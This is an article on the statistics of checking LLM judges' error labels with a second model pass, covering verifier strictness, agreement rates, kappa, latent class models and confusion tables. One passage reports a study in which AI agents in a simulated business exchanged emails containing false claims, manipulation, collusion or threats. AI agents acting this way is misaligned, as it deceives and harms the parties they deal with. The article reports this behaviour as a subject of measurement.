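A larger model is not always a better checker. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) compares several models given the same evidence for 300 claims. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters judged 186 claims correctly, while one with 27 billion judged 156 correctly. The larger model's definite verdicts were slightly more accurate, but it answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the smaller one. A model that withholds a verdict this often might flag a large share of the correct labels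 when used to check error labels.

The same researchers tested a longer check in which one model audited evidence that another had quoted, and software turned the results into a verdict. When the larger Qwen model filled every role, the check raised its score from 156 to 176. The score was 177 when a Gemma model from Google did the auditing, so using a verifier from another company made almost no difference in this test.

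Of these studies, only the tutoring study found self-checking clearly better, perhaps because its labels depend heavily on interpretation. A different model may apply labels such as "prompting" and "probing" differently, whereas the correctness of a mathematical solution doesn't depend on interpretation. If so, a different model is a safer choice for checking "sign error", where the verifier compares magnitudes, than for "wrong method". But the problems with the study's reference labels could also explain the result, so it would be unwise to base a rule on it.

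### Trying the candidates

No general ranking of models will settle the choice, but a small test can. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap in errors directly, and separates the rate of accepted mistakes into two parts: how often the first model is wrong, and how often the verifier accepts those particular mistakes. In the terms used for error labels, this is

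wrong labels confirmed = (1 − p) × (1 − s)

The developer therefore needs to measure s on the mistakes that the first-pass judge really makes. Invented wrong labels may be much easier to catch. A test could go like this:

1. **Have people label a sample of failed responses without seeing any model's labels.** None of the candidate models should help to make the reference, as Gemini did in the tutoring study.
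2. **Sort the first-pass labels into right and wrong.** If few are wrong, look for more. Because t and s have separate denominators, extra wrong labels won't distort either rate.
3. **Run every candidate on the same cases with the same prompt.** Include the first-pass model in a fresh session, and check one label per call. When Peng and colleagues put four or five coding requirements into one call, every model they tested became less accurate.
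4. **Have each candidate label the responses from scratch as well.** If this works as well as checking, the benefit comes from a second reading.
5. **Compare t, s and the repair rate (c), first overall and then for each common label.** GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy on research reports was 95.1% for formatting requirements but 86.4% for logical ones, and an error-label verifier could be just as uneven.

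Suppose the test gives these made-up results, with c at 0.80 for both candidates. The last three columns show the accuracy after replacement for first-pass judges of different quality.

| Candidate | t | s | First pass 60% right | First pass 80% right | First pass 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | 0.97 | 0.30 | 67.8% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| Different model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 73.2% | 81.6% | 85.8% |

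The different model catches twice as many wrong labels as the other candidate, but it is the better choice only for the weakest first pass. When the first pass is 90% right, both candidates make the labels worse, so the developer is better off keeping the original labels or changing the policy.

If a person reads every label the check rejects, the different model looks much better than the judge's own model. With 1,000 labels, 80% of them right after the first pass, the different model would raise accuracy to 92% and leave the person 200 labels to read. The judge's own model would raise it to 86% and leave 84 to read.

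## What the agreement rate between two passes measures

A test like this needs human labels, and many pipelines have few or none. They do have the agreement rate, which is the share of first-pass labels that the verifier confirms. Calculating it requires no extra work, and readers can easily take a high rate as evidence that the labels are right.

A verifier confirms a label in two situations: the label is right and the verifier recognizes that, or the label is wrong and the verifier misses the mistake. Adding the two gives

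agreement rate = p × t + (1 − p) × (1 − s)

Only the first term consists of right labels, so

accuracy of confirmed labels = p × t / agreement rate

Suppose two verifiers check the same 1,000 labels, of which 800 are right (p = 0.80).

| | Lenient verifier | Strict verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation rate on right labels (t) | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Rejection rate on wrong labels (s) | 0.25 | 0.70 |
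| Right labels confirmed | 768 | 720 |
| Wrong labels confirmed | 150 | 60 |
| Agreement rate | 91.8% | 78.0% |
| Accuracy of confirmed labels | 83.7% | 92.3% |

The lenient verifier confirms 138 more labels than the strict one, but 90 of those are wrong. A developer who keeps only confirmed labels should therefore choose the strict verifier, even though it agrees less often and discards 80 correct labels instead of 32. A verifier that confirmed every label would have a 100% agreement rate but leave the accuracy at 80%.

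The agreement rate isn't an estimate of first-pass accuracy either, because the two are equal only when the verifier rejects as many right labels as it confirms wrong ones. The strict verifier rejects 80 right labels and confirms 60 wrong ones, so its agreement rate happens to be close to the true accuracy of 80%. The lenient verifier rejects only 32 right labels and confirms 150 wrong ones, so its agreement rate is higher than the true accuracy.

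One agreement rate can describe very different pipelines. These three all have a rate of 83%, about the same as the one that Agarwal and colleagues report for LinAlg-Bench:

| First-pass accuracy (p) | t | s | Accuracy of confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 95% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 98.4% |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.35 | 68.7% |

A rising agreement rate is just as ambiguous. If the first pass improved from 80% to 90% accuracy, the lenient verifier's agreement rate would rise only from 91.8% to 93.9%. It would rise almost as much, to 93.8%, if the first pass stayed the same and s fell from 0.25 to 0.15. A developer who rewrites both prompts and sees agreement rise by two points can't tell which of these happened.

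The agreement rate also depends on whether the denominator includes flagged cases. If a verifier confirms 780 of 1,000 labels, rejects 170 and flags 50, it agrees with 78.0% of all labels but 82.1% of the 950 it decided.

### How often models confirm something wrong

A rejection rate as low as 0.25 is plausible. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and the same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. This resembles checking an error label, because the feedback is a claim about what went wrong in someone's work. The judging prompt included the problem, the student's program, a corrected version, the test results and an instruction to identify the student's mistakes before judging the feedback.

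Human experts labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 7.6% of them invalid. Most of the 14 models confirmed more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A model with exactly those rates would confirm 94.4% of all the feedback, and 94.0% of what it confirmed would be valid, only slightly more than the 92.4% that was valid before the check.

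Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the highest share of any model, but confirmed only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest. At those rates, its agreement rate would be about 81%, and 95.6% of the feedback it confirmed would be valid. Nearly four in five of its rejections would be mistaken, though, because valid feedback was much more common than invalid feedback.

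Another 9.7% of the judgments were unusable, mostly because a reply had missing fields or didn't reproduce the feedback closely enough for software to match it to the original. Looser matching reduced this to 3.5%.

The researchers estimated what share of each model's feedback was valid. The worst single judge was off by as much as 17.6 percentage points. A majority vote of all 14 judges was off by up to 14.8 points, or 4.8 after the researchers repaired the unusable replies. A "minority veto", which counts feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, was off by at most 2.8 points.

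The veto still caught only 30.9% of the invalid feedback. Its estimates were close because its mistakes nearly cancelled out. In every 1,000 pieces of feedback, it would reject about 42 valid ones and confirm about 52 invalid ones. An error-label pipeline could similarly report nearly the right number of wrong labels while flagging mostly the wrong ones. A different voting rule wouldn't have solved this, because all 14 models missed the same 26% of the invalid feedback (29% according to a figure caption).

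### Working backwards from confirmation rates

Jain and colleagues' other correction uses the agreement formula. Having 14 models write feedback and 14 judge it gives 196 confirmation rates. A regression fits each writer's accuracy and each judge's t and s to those rates, while keeping the estimates close to the human labels.

With human labels for five of the six writers, the largest error for the sixth averaged 1.2 points. With labels for one writer, the regression did about as well as the best vote. Without any human labels, it was off by up to 15.8 points, even though it had 196 rates to estimate 42 unknowns from.

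The formula explains why so many agreement rates weren't enough to determine the judges' accuracy. Suppose two first-pass judges are 90% and 80% accurate, and a verifier has t = 0.95 and s = 0.50. The verifier confirms 90.5% of the first judge's labels and 86.0% of the second's. If the judges were instead 95% and 90% accurate, a verifier with t = 0.95 and s = 0.95 would produce the same two rates. Adding other lenient verifiers doesn't help, because halving the judges' error rates and raising each verifier's s to match would leave their rates unchanged too. Some human labels are needed to determine which accuracies are correct.

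The regression also assumes that a judge's t and s are the same no matter who wrote the feedback. It corrects only the overall count, so a developer can't use it to find which labels to change.

### Whether newer models still do this

The models Jain and colleagues tested are now old (the newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 generations), and they judged programming feedback rather than error labels. But newer models can also combine high agreement with poor detection. In Tang and Qu's forced-choice test, the three LLMs that missed most of the unsupported English labels still matched the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of the pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did (93.4%). Most of the benchmark's labels were right, so a model could score well on agreement by rarely rejecting a label.

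*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in training, concludes that model-based verifiers lean towards accepting answers, but it cites one verifier that rejected 39.2% of correct responses. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents, and every model's programs were too strict. They accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones.

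Some checks are good at both confirming and rejecting claims. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared short science answers with checklists of ten specific points. It recognized 99.9% of the points that were present and rejected 89.6% of those that were absent. The answers were artificial, and each point was a single checkable claim, which probably made the task easier than most error labelling.

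### What Cohen's kappa corrects

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa along with the agreement rate or instead of it, because two raters who mostly use the same label will often agree by chance. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the share of cases to which one rater gives the label multiplied by the share to which the other rater gives it.

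Suppose two people independently label 100 failures. Each uses "hallucination" 90 times and "sign error" 10 times. They agree on 85 hallucinations and 5 sign errors, so their observed agreement is 90%. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) works through a case with the same totals and describes the agreement beyond chance as only moderate. The low kappa reflects real disagreement about the rarer label. Of the 15 failures that at least one of the two people called sign errors, they agreed on only 5.

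If one label is common enough, 90% agreement can be worse than chance. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, gives the example of a label that covers 95% of cases, where chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement. If both raters use the same single label for every case, kappa is undefined because its formula becomes 0 / 0.

Percent agreement and kappa can also differ widely for LLM judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with people's preferences between chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. Chance agreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa seems to include them.

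### Why kappa fails for a verifier

Kappa estimates chance agreement by multiplying the two raters' shares of each label. As Artstein and Poesio explain, this assumes that neither rater's choice affects the other's. The assumption is false for a verifier, which starts from the first-pass label. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected when both raters favor common labels, but not for agreement that arises because the verifier read the first label and went along with it.

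The table below shows kappa for the two verifiers from the start of this section, assuming 24% expected agreement, which is roughly what the label counts in LinAlg-Bench would give. The first row adds a verifier that confirms every label.

| Verifier | Agreement rate | Kappa | Accuracy of confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 100% | 1.00 | 80.0% |
| Lenient | 91.8% | 0.89 | 83.7% |
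| Strict | 78.0% | 0.71 | 92.3% |

Kappa puts the three in exactly the wrong order. A verifier that never reads the response would get a perfect score.

Anchoring makes this problem worse. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' compliance test, GPT-4.1 agreed with the classifier's wrong labels more often when it could see them. That extra agreement would have raised kappa, making the labels look more reliable.

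Kappa is more useful for relabelling, where the second call never sees the first label. Even then, it measures consistency rather than accuracy. Artstein and Poesio point out that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. This is especially likely with two calls to the same model.

Kappa between the two calls is unnecessary when human labels are available. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that when the right answers are known, a judge's accuracy matters more than its consistency with another rater. Its recommended measure, applied to a verifier, is the average of t and s, which is 60.5% for the lenient verifier and 80% for the strict one. The separate values are more useful to a developer, though, because t matters more than s when most labels are right.

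### When a judge agrees with itself

Another common test is to run the same judge twice and compare the results. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) uses this test in a study of 2,583 emails between AI agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted each email into one of four groups. One group, "misaligned", was for emails containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats.

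On a sample of 200 emails, two passes at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.2 agreed on every email's group, for a kappa of 1.00.

One of the researchers labelled a separate set of 50 emails, and the judge matched 92.0% of those labels. But its sensitivity, the share of misaligned emails it caught, was only 0.571. Its specificity, the share of other emails it correctly left unflagged, was 0.977. These figures imply that the researcher labelled seven of the 50 emails as misaligned, and that the judge caught four of those and wrongly flagged one other email.

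The researchers also tried judges from two other companies, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Both gave all 50 emails the same top-level labels as Claude, so all three models missed the same three misaligned emails. Perfect agreement between models from different companies was no better evidence of accuracy than perfect agreement between two runs of one model.

The misses could matter a lot for the study's main result. The full pipeline classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned. A correction for the judge's measured errors raises this to 18.7%:

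true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the agreement formula rearranged. The sensitivity comes from only seven emails, so the 95% interval for the corrected share runs from 6.7% to 55.7%. The person who labelled the emails had also written the definitions. The correction covers only the judge that reads the text. The full pipeline also checks factual claims against the simulation's records and can catch falsehoods that the text doesn't reveal. The sensitivity is therefore a rough figure, but the 200 matching pairs clearly contained no information about it. Li, Acquisti and colleagues describe the repeated run as a consistency check rather than validation.

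A judge's apparent consistency also depends on its settings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested LLMs on essay scoring and found that sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Changing the temperature hardly affected how harsh the judges were on average. Setting the temperature to 0, as LinAlg-Bench does for both calls, can therefore make a judge more repeatable without making it more accurate.

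A systematic bias can be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favored answers based on their position, even though both judges had a test-retest reliability above 0.95. The judges' choices differed from an even split between the two positions by 19.2 and 12.5 percentage points.

### What repeated verdicts reveal without human labels

Repeated verdicts can sometimes provide more information than a single agreement rate. Suppose a developer runs the strict verifier ten times on each label and counts the confirmations. If the verdicts were independent, a right label would get about nine confirmations and a wrong one about three. The counts would form two clusters, and the developer could estimate p, t and s from their sizes and positions without any human labels.

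This method is called a latent class model because it treats whether each label is correct as a hidden category. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (Zhang and Martinez, 2025) shows that three verdicts per item are enough if they are independent and the verifier confirms correct labels more often than wrong ones. The second condition is necessary because a good verifier checking mostly correct labels can produce the same counts as a verifier that checks mostly wrong labels and confirms wrong ones more often than correct ones.

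Repeated LLM verdicts are far from independent. Zhang and Martinez had seven open models judge whether answers to 250 reasoning questions matched a reference, using three prompts and ten repeats each, for 52,500 judgments. On the 150 questions with an even split of right and wrong answers, the correlation between repeats ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten repeats are therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent verdicts under the formula that gave Kohli's nine judges about two effective votes, and even unlimited repeats would be equivalent to no more than two.

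A latent class model that ignores this correlation treats consistency as accuracy. Most items get nearly ten confirmations or nearly none, so the model's estimate of the judge's error rate is very low. The model underestimated the combined error rate, (1 − t) + (1 − s), in all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set, typically by 31 points. Its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value.

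Zhang and Martinez's own model estimates the correlation too, which requires more repeats. Four aren't always enough. For example, these two situations produce exactly the same pattern of counts over four repeats:

| Right items (p) | t | s | Correlation between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Five repeats are enough to tell them apart, and are enough in almost every other case. But if the repeats always match, no number is enough, because each item then provides only a single yes or no. Repeats almost always match when the verifier runs at temperature 0, so a developer has to raise the temperature before using the method.

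The new model does much better, but the information in the repeats still limits its estimates. On the evenly split questions, about 90% of its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted contained the true value, but the intervals averaged 53 percentage points wide, so they often ruled out very little. In simulations with ten repeats and a correlation of 0.75, the model still underestimated the combined error rate by 10 points.

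Other statistics that need no human labels have a similar weakness. Zhu calculated a standard measure of how consistently the checklist points rank the answers. It was nearly the same for Claude Haiku's verdicts (0.5223) as for the correct ones (0.5231), even though 4.7% of Claude Haiku's verdicts were wrong.

The latent class model's performance depends mostly on the gap between how often the judge confirms right items and how often it confirms wrong ones, which equals t + s − 1. Zhang and Martinez found that the model couldn't reliably tell right items from wrong ones when the gap was below about 0.2. The strict verifier has a gap of 0.60, but the lenient one has a gap of only 0.21. A model at the limits Jain and colleagues reported would also have a gap of 0.21. A developer needs some human labels to find out which kind of verifier they have.

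In three settings with a gap of about 0.16, revealing the true labels for only five to seven items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct items from 28.6 points to 3.0. This overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose items with about the same proportion of correct answers as the whole set, which a developer couldn't do without already knowing the answers. The labels also didn't help the model identify which of the remaining items were correct.

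## Reading disagreements label by label

An overall agreement rate also combines labels that are easy to check with ones that are hard. In LinAlg-Bench, the verifier confirmed 83.0% of first-pass labels on 3×3 matrices, 83.2% on 4×4 matrices and 82.0% on 5×5 matrices. Across all 1,156 failures, it rejected or flagged about 202 labels. The similar confirmation rates don't establish that labels were as easy to check on large matrices as on small ones.

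Agarwal and colleagues also give the rate for each label. The table below lists these rates, and its last column shows how many 5×5 failures ended up with each label. The last four labels apply only to eigenvalue problems.

| Label | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 | Failures at 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 100% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 312 |
| Sign error | 100% | 91.7% | 82.5% | 114 |
| Arithmetic error | 82.9% | 68.3% | 70.2% | 118 |
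| Misread input | 87.5% | 75.0% | 68.1% | 47 |
| Wrong method | 100% | 88.9% | 68.3% | 41 |
| Truncated response | 100% | 83.3% | 63.6% | 11 |
| Memory loss | – | 100% | 57.1% | 7 |
| Other | 0% | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| False verification | – | 0% | 83.3% | 6 |
| Variable entanglement | – | 20% | 0% | 1 |
| Algebraic precedence | – | 0% | – | 0 |
| Generation loop | – | 100% | 0% | 1 |

The published rates omit "carry-down error" and "wrong format", although 22 failures have those labels. This omission matters most at 3×3, where "arithmetic error" and "misread input" seem to account for only seven of the 17 disputes. The other ten must involve "other" or the two missing labels.

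### How a flat rate hides a decline

Hallucinations are relatively easy to recognize, and their share of the failures rose from 17.0% at 3×3 to 47.1% at 5×5, which kept the average up.

Taking them out of the count gives a different picture:

| | 3×3 | 4×4 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 83.0% | 83.2% | 82.0% |
| All labels except "hallucination" | about 80% | about 80% | about 73% |

At 5×5, for example, the verifier confirmed about 543 of 662 labels. About 289 of those were hallucinations, which leaves 254 confirmed out of 350. If hallucinations had still been only 17% of the failures, the overall rate at 5×5 would have been about 76%:

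0.17 × 92.7% + 0.83 × 72.5% = 75.9%

These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying the published rates by counts of final labels, while the verifier checked first-pass labels. The multiplication reproduces the overall 82.0% at 5×5, but it doesn't fit at 3×3, where no whole number of confirmations out of the 29 final "arithmetic error" labels gives 82.9%. Since 29 out of 35 would give that rate, the first pass probably used the label 35 times. If the count of "hallucination" labels changed similarly, the figures in the table could be off by a point or two.

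The 3×3 figure is also based on only 83 labels, so the drop from 3×3 to 5×5 could, by itself, be due to chance. The 4×4 figure is based on 287 labels and is almost the same as the 3×3 figure, so chance is less likely. The pipeline's agreement with human labels also fell, from 100% at 3×3 to 89.7% at 5×5.

### A cutoff that spares the common labels

Agarwal and colleagues exclude a label from their analysis of error rates at any size where its agreement is below 70%, and some labels are excluded at every size. This removes 42 failures (3.6% of the total), all with rare labels such as "memory loss" and "other". They describe agreement on their five main labels, the first five in the table, as consistent across all sizes.

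Three of those five labels also fall below 70%: "arithmetic error" at 4×4 (68.3%), and "misread input" (68.1%) and "wrong method" (68.3%) at 5×5. Applying the rule to them would remove another 164 failures, for a total of 206, or 18%.

Removing them wouldn't make much sense either, because the data can't show whether true rates this close to the 70% cutoff are above or below it. At 5×5, the 95% interval for "wrong method" is about 53% to 80%. The interval for "truncated response", which the rule excludes at that size, is about 35% to 85%.

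A more useful test is whether the disputed labels could overturn a conclusion. A label's lowest possible share counts only its confirmed cases, and its highest also counts every disputed case, whatever label the first pass gave it.

| Share of failures | 3×3 | 5×5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 17%–34% | 44%–62% |
| Arithmetic error | 29%–46% | 13%–31% |

The two ranges for "hallucination" don't overlap, so the disputes can't account for the rise in hallucinations, the paper's main finding. The ranges for "arithmetic error" overlap slightly, so the disputes could account for its fall from 29.0% to 17.8%, but only if nearly all of them were resolved in the direction that shrinks the fall. This test assumes that confirmed labels are right, which is unsafe if the verifier is lenient.

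### Building a confusion table

The rates also don't show which label the verifier would have chosen instead. A developer needs a confusion table for that, with a row for each first-pass label and a column for each label the verifier could choose, plus one for flags. Confirmed labels lie on the diagonal, and every other cell counts one kind of dispute. Agarwal and colleagues publish no such table, so readers can't tell whether the verifier would have labeled the disputed arithmetic errors at 5×5 as sign errors, misread matrices or something else.

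It is best to start with the labels that have the most disputes rather than the lowest confirmation rates. At 5×5, the verifier confirmed only 25% of the "other" labels, but that left just three disputes. It confirmed 70.2% of the "arithmetic error" labels, which left about 35 disputes, the most of any label.

A study of citation errors gives a real example of a confusion table. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, had three models with web search write bibliographic entries for 931 papers. Software compared each field, such as the title or year, with the correct record and settled most cases. An LLM judge then labelled the remaining errors in one of three ways:

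- **Partly correct:** The value overlaps with the right one.
- **Substituted:** The value belongs to a different paper.
- **Fabricated:** The value has no identifiable source.

A person independently labelled 521 of the same fields. The table compares a judge with this person instead of a verifier, but it works the same way.

| Judge's label | Person: fabricated | Person: partly correct | Person: substituted |
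|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | **98** | 44 | 16 |
| Partly correct | 1 | **252** | 12 |
| Substituted | 13 | 16 | **69** |

The judge and the person agreed on 419 fields, or 80.4%, and Cohen's kappa was 0.67. Those figures don't show how the 102 disagreements affected the count for each label. The two disagreed about "substituted" 57 times, but the judge counted 98 and the person 97 because the disagreements in each direction nearly cancelled out. For "fabricated", the judge counted 158 and the person only 112. Reporting the judge's count would have overstated fabrication in this sample by about 40%.

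### When the changes go one way

In the citation table, the person changed 44 labels from "fabricated" to "partly correct" and only one in the opposite direction. When disagreements are this lopsided, the two raters are usually applying different rules.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the rule by grouping the disagreements by field. Of the 44 changes, 37 concerned the entry type, which records whether a source is a journal article, a conference paper or something else. When a model filed a journal article under "misc", a catch-all type, the judge labeled the type fabricated, while the person labeled it partly correct. The judge's criteria gave examples of partial matches for authors, venues, titles, pages, years and identifiers, but none for entry types. Adding a sentence about entry types to the criteria might have settled nearly all of these cases.

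The other troublesome field was the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, with 29 disagreements in 76 cases. The paper attributes them to models giving the DOI of a preprint instead of the published version. The judge labeled these DOIs "substituted", as if they belonged to a different paper, and the person changed the label to "partly correct". But the table has only 16 such changes, so at least 13 disagreements must have another cause. A developer who added a rule about preprints would still have to look for it.

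Together the two fields account for 66 of the 102 disagreements, and kappa rises to 0.84 without them. That figure fairly describes the judge's performance on the other seven fields, but quoting it as the judge's overall reliability would be a mistake because the judge also labelled the two difficult fields.

LinAlg-Bench also shows signs of one-way changes. If the first pass used "arithmetic error" 35 times at 3×3, the verifier moved six cases out of that category and none into it. At 4×4, the verifier rejected every "algebraic precedence" label, and none remain in the final data.

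One-way changes can also be exactly what a developer wants, especially when they move cases out of a catch-all label. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FormalRx*, built a dataset of mistakes in translating mathematics into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Their pipeline had three steps:

1. **Introduce an error.** Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote correct translations so that each contained a chosen type of mistake from a taxonomy of 28. This produced 70,832 flawed translations.
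2. **Compile.** Software discarded the ones that weren't valid Lean, leaving 56,673.
3. **Check the label.** A second call to the same model compared the flawed version with the original and confirmed or replaced the label. The dataset kept the 52,521 items that passed this step.

In one example, the first call changed "if and only if" to "implies" and labelled the result "conclusion error", a category based on where the mistake occurs. The second call relabelled it "logical connective misuse". Its prompt had a rule giving the kind of mistake priority over its location. With such a rule, the confusion table should show many cases moved out of the location-based labels and few moved into them.

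It isn't clear how often that happened, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many labels the second call changed. Two location-based labels, "missing premise" and "conclusion error", are still the most common in the finished dataset, with 22.9% of the items. Wang and colleagues also prompted the second call to assume that most of the first labels were reliable, which may have discouraged changes.

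Lean experts rated the second call's output correct in 86.2% of 240 judgments, compared with 78.3% for the first call's. The paper cites this difference as evidence that the second call corrects mistakes. However, the figures don't show how much the second call improved the labels, because the experts also had to judge whether the first call had introduced the intended error, and the paper doesn't compare labels for the same items before and after the check.

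The next step is to read some of the cases in the lopsided cell, because a confusion table can't show which label is right. If the verifier is right, its rule belongs in the first-pass prompt too, but if the first pass is right, the verifier's question needs to change. Until this is settled, it would be safer not to apply those replacements automatically, because they change the totals that readers rely on.

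### When two labels trade places

Suppose a verifier changes 11 labels from "sign error" to "wrong method" and 9 from "wrong method" to "sign error". Many of the responses are like the one that ends in −42, where the model wrote the determinant formula backwards. The totals hardly change, but a researcher who studied the "wrong method" cases would get a mixture of both kinds of error.

This pattern suggests that the definitions overlap. In a manual check of 200 items from the FormalRx dataset, 196 labels were right, and most of the four errors were between neighbouring categories. Four cases prove little, but the definitions show how such errors could arise. For example, changing a variable from an integer to a natural number is an "object type error" if the theorem depends on negative numbers, and a "domain constraint error" if the change only narrows the variable's range. The labeller has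 to understand the theorem to choose between them.

Another overlap in the taxonomy looks like an oversight. The label "operator precedence error" is for missing or misplaced parentheses, but the definition of "operator confusion" also covers changes to parentheses. When both labels fit, the priority order favors "operator confusion", yet Wang and colleagues use a missing pair of parentheses as their example of an "operator precedence error". Two calls could therefore follow the same taxonomy and still choose different labels.

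The remedy is to add a rule to both prompts that separates the two labels, such as "A formula with its terms reversed is a sign error if the result has the right magnitude." The developer should then rerun both calls on new cases as well as the disputed ones, since a rule written to fit 20 examples may not settle the next 20. If the two calls still swap the labels, and people can't reliably tell them apart either, it is better to merge them. The merged label would be less informative, but its count wouldn't depend on which of the two labels the judge happened to choose.

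### When a label is too rare to measure

At 4×4, the verifier confirmed 20% of the "variable entanglement" labels. Only one failure at that size ended up with the label, so the verifier must have confirmed one label out of five. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 4% to 62%, so the label could be nearly useless or fairly good.

High confirmation rates can be just as uninformative. The 100% for "wrong method" at 3×3 probably comes from one case, and the 100% for "memory loss" at 4×4 probably comes from two. Two confirmations out of two are compatible with a true rate as low as 34%.

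A rare label has only a handful of cases in its row of a confusion table. Two cases in the same cell are a poor reason to rewrite a definition, even if they look like a pattern. A developer would need about 80 cases to measure a rate near 70% to within 10 points. Combining matrix sizes helps a little, but for "memory loss" it gives only roughly six confirmations out of nine, with an interval for the confirmation rate from about 35% to 88%.

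With so few cases, a person can read them all. If the label isn't important enough to justify that, the developer can merge it with a related one, or publish the count without an agreement rate.

Rare labels need this care even when a paper excludes them from its main analysis. Agarwal and colleagues write that none of their quantitative claims depend on labels below their cutoff. But one of their three arguments for a working-memory limit in models is that "generation loop", "memory loss" and "variable entanglement" never occur at 3×3 and appear only on larger matrices. All three labels fall below the cutoff for at least one matrix size, and together they cover 27 of the 1,056 failures on larger matrices. At the same rate, the 100 failures at 3×3 would include between two and three such cases on average, with about a 7.5% chance of seeing none. Their absence at 3×3 fits the argument but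 is weak evidence for it, even if all 27 labels are right.

### When a response is too long to trace

Sometimes the verifier can't find the mistake even when the label definitions are clear. The working for a 5×5 determinant may contain hundreds of numbers, any of which could be the first wrong one. If the two calls pick different steps as the first error, they may choose different labels even though they apply the definitions in the same way.

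In a confusion table for such responses, disputes are scattered over many columns, and there are often many flags. A row of 50 arithmetic errors might have 28 confirmations, 5 changes to "sign error", 4 to "misread input", 3 to "memory loss" and 10 flags. To check whether length is responsible, the developer can make separate tables for short and long responses. If the second call confirms 48 of 50 arithmetic errors in short responses, the definition of "arithmetic error" is probably fine.

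The LinAlg-Bench rates are consistent with this explanation. Agreement on "sign error" fell from 100% to 91.7% to 82.5% as the matrices grew, even though that label's definition didn't depend on size. Agreement on "hallucination", a label that rarely requires tracing every step, was almost the same at 4×4 and 5×5. But larger matrices also changed which models failed and what kinds of mistakes they made, so length may not be the only cause. Comparing long and short responses to problems of the same size would be a better test.

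Rewriting the definitions won't help here. The verifier needs a shorter search, and there are several ways to provide one:

- **Let code do part of the search.** Software can recompute each intermediate value that it can extract, and pass the first mismatch to the verifier.
- **Pass on the location.** The verifier could receive the number of the step that the first-pass judge objected to, without the explanation, and first confirm that everything before it is correct. The drawback is that a wrong step number could mislead it.
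- **Supply a correct solution to compare.** This works best when the response follows the same method as the solution. Otherwise the intermediate values won't line up.
- **Send long responses to a person.** A length limit is easy to apply, and the separate tables for short and long responses show where to set it.

The second call in the FormalRx pipeline had an unusually easy search because it could compare the flawed translation with a nearly identical correct one. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 saw only the original problem and a translation, and had to decide whether the translation was wrong and, if so, how. Its error type matched the dataset's for 33.8% of the items. The test also differed in other ways, since its prompt listed the categories without defining them and about a quarter of the translations were correct. Still, an error label can be hard to assign without a correct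 version for comparison, even if it is easy to check with one.

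## Testing the final labels against human labels

A confusion table shows where the two calls disagree, but someone has to label the responses independently to determine which is right. Agarwal and colleagues did this for 593 of the 1,156 failures in LinAlg-Bench and compared their labels with the pipeline's final labels. The match counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Matrix size | Failures | Labelled by hand | Final labels that matched |
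|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100 | 42 | 42 (100%) |
| 4×4 | 394 | 183 | 177 (96.7%) |
| 5×5 | 662 | 368 | 330 (89.7%) |
| All | 1,156 | 593 | 549 (92.6%) |

This is a good result for a task with more than ten labels, and the sample is unusually large. The perfect score at 3×3 does not rule out a few wrong labels, though. If five of the 100 labels were wrong, a random sample of 42 would miss all five about 6% of the time.

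One weakness of the comparison is that the people who wrote the paper also did the human labelling. They worked independently of the pipeline, which is much better than approving its labels, but they knew what they meant by each definition. An outsider with only the written taxonomy might have agreed with the pipeline less often.

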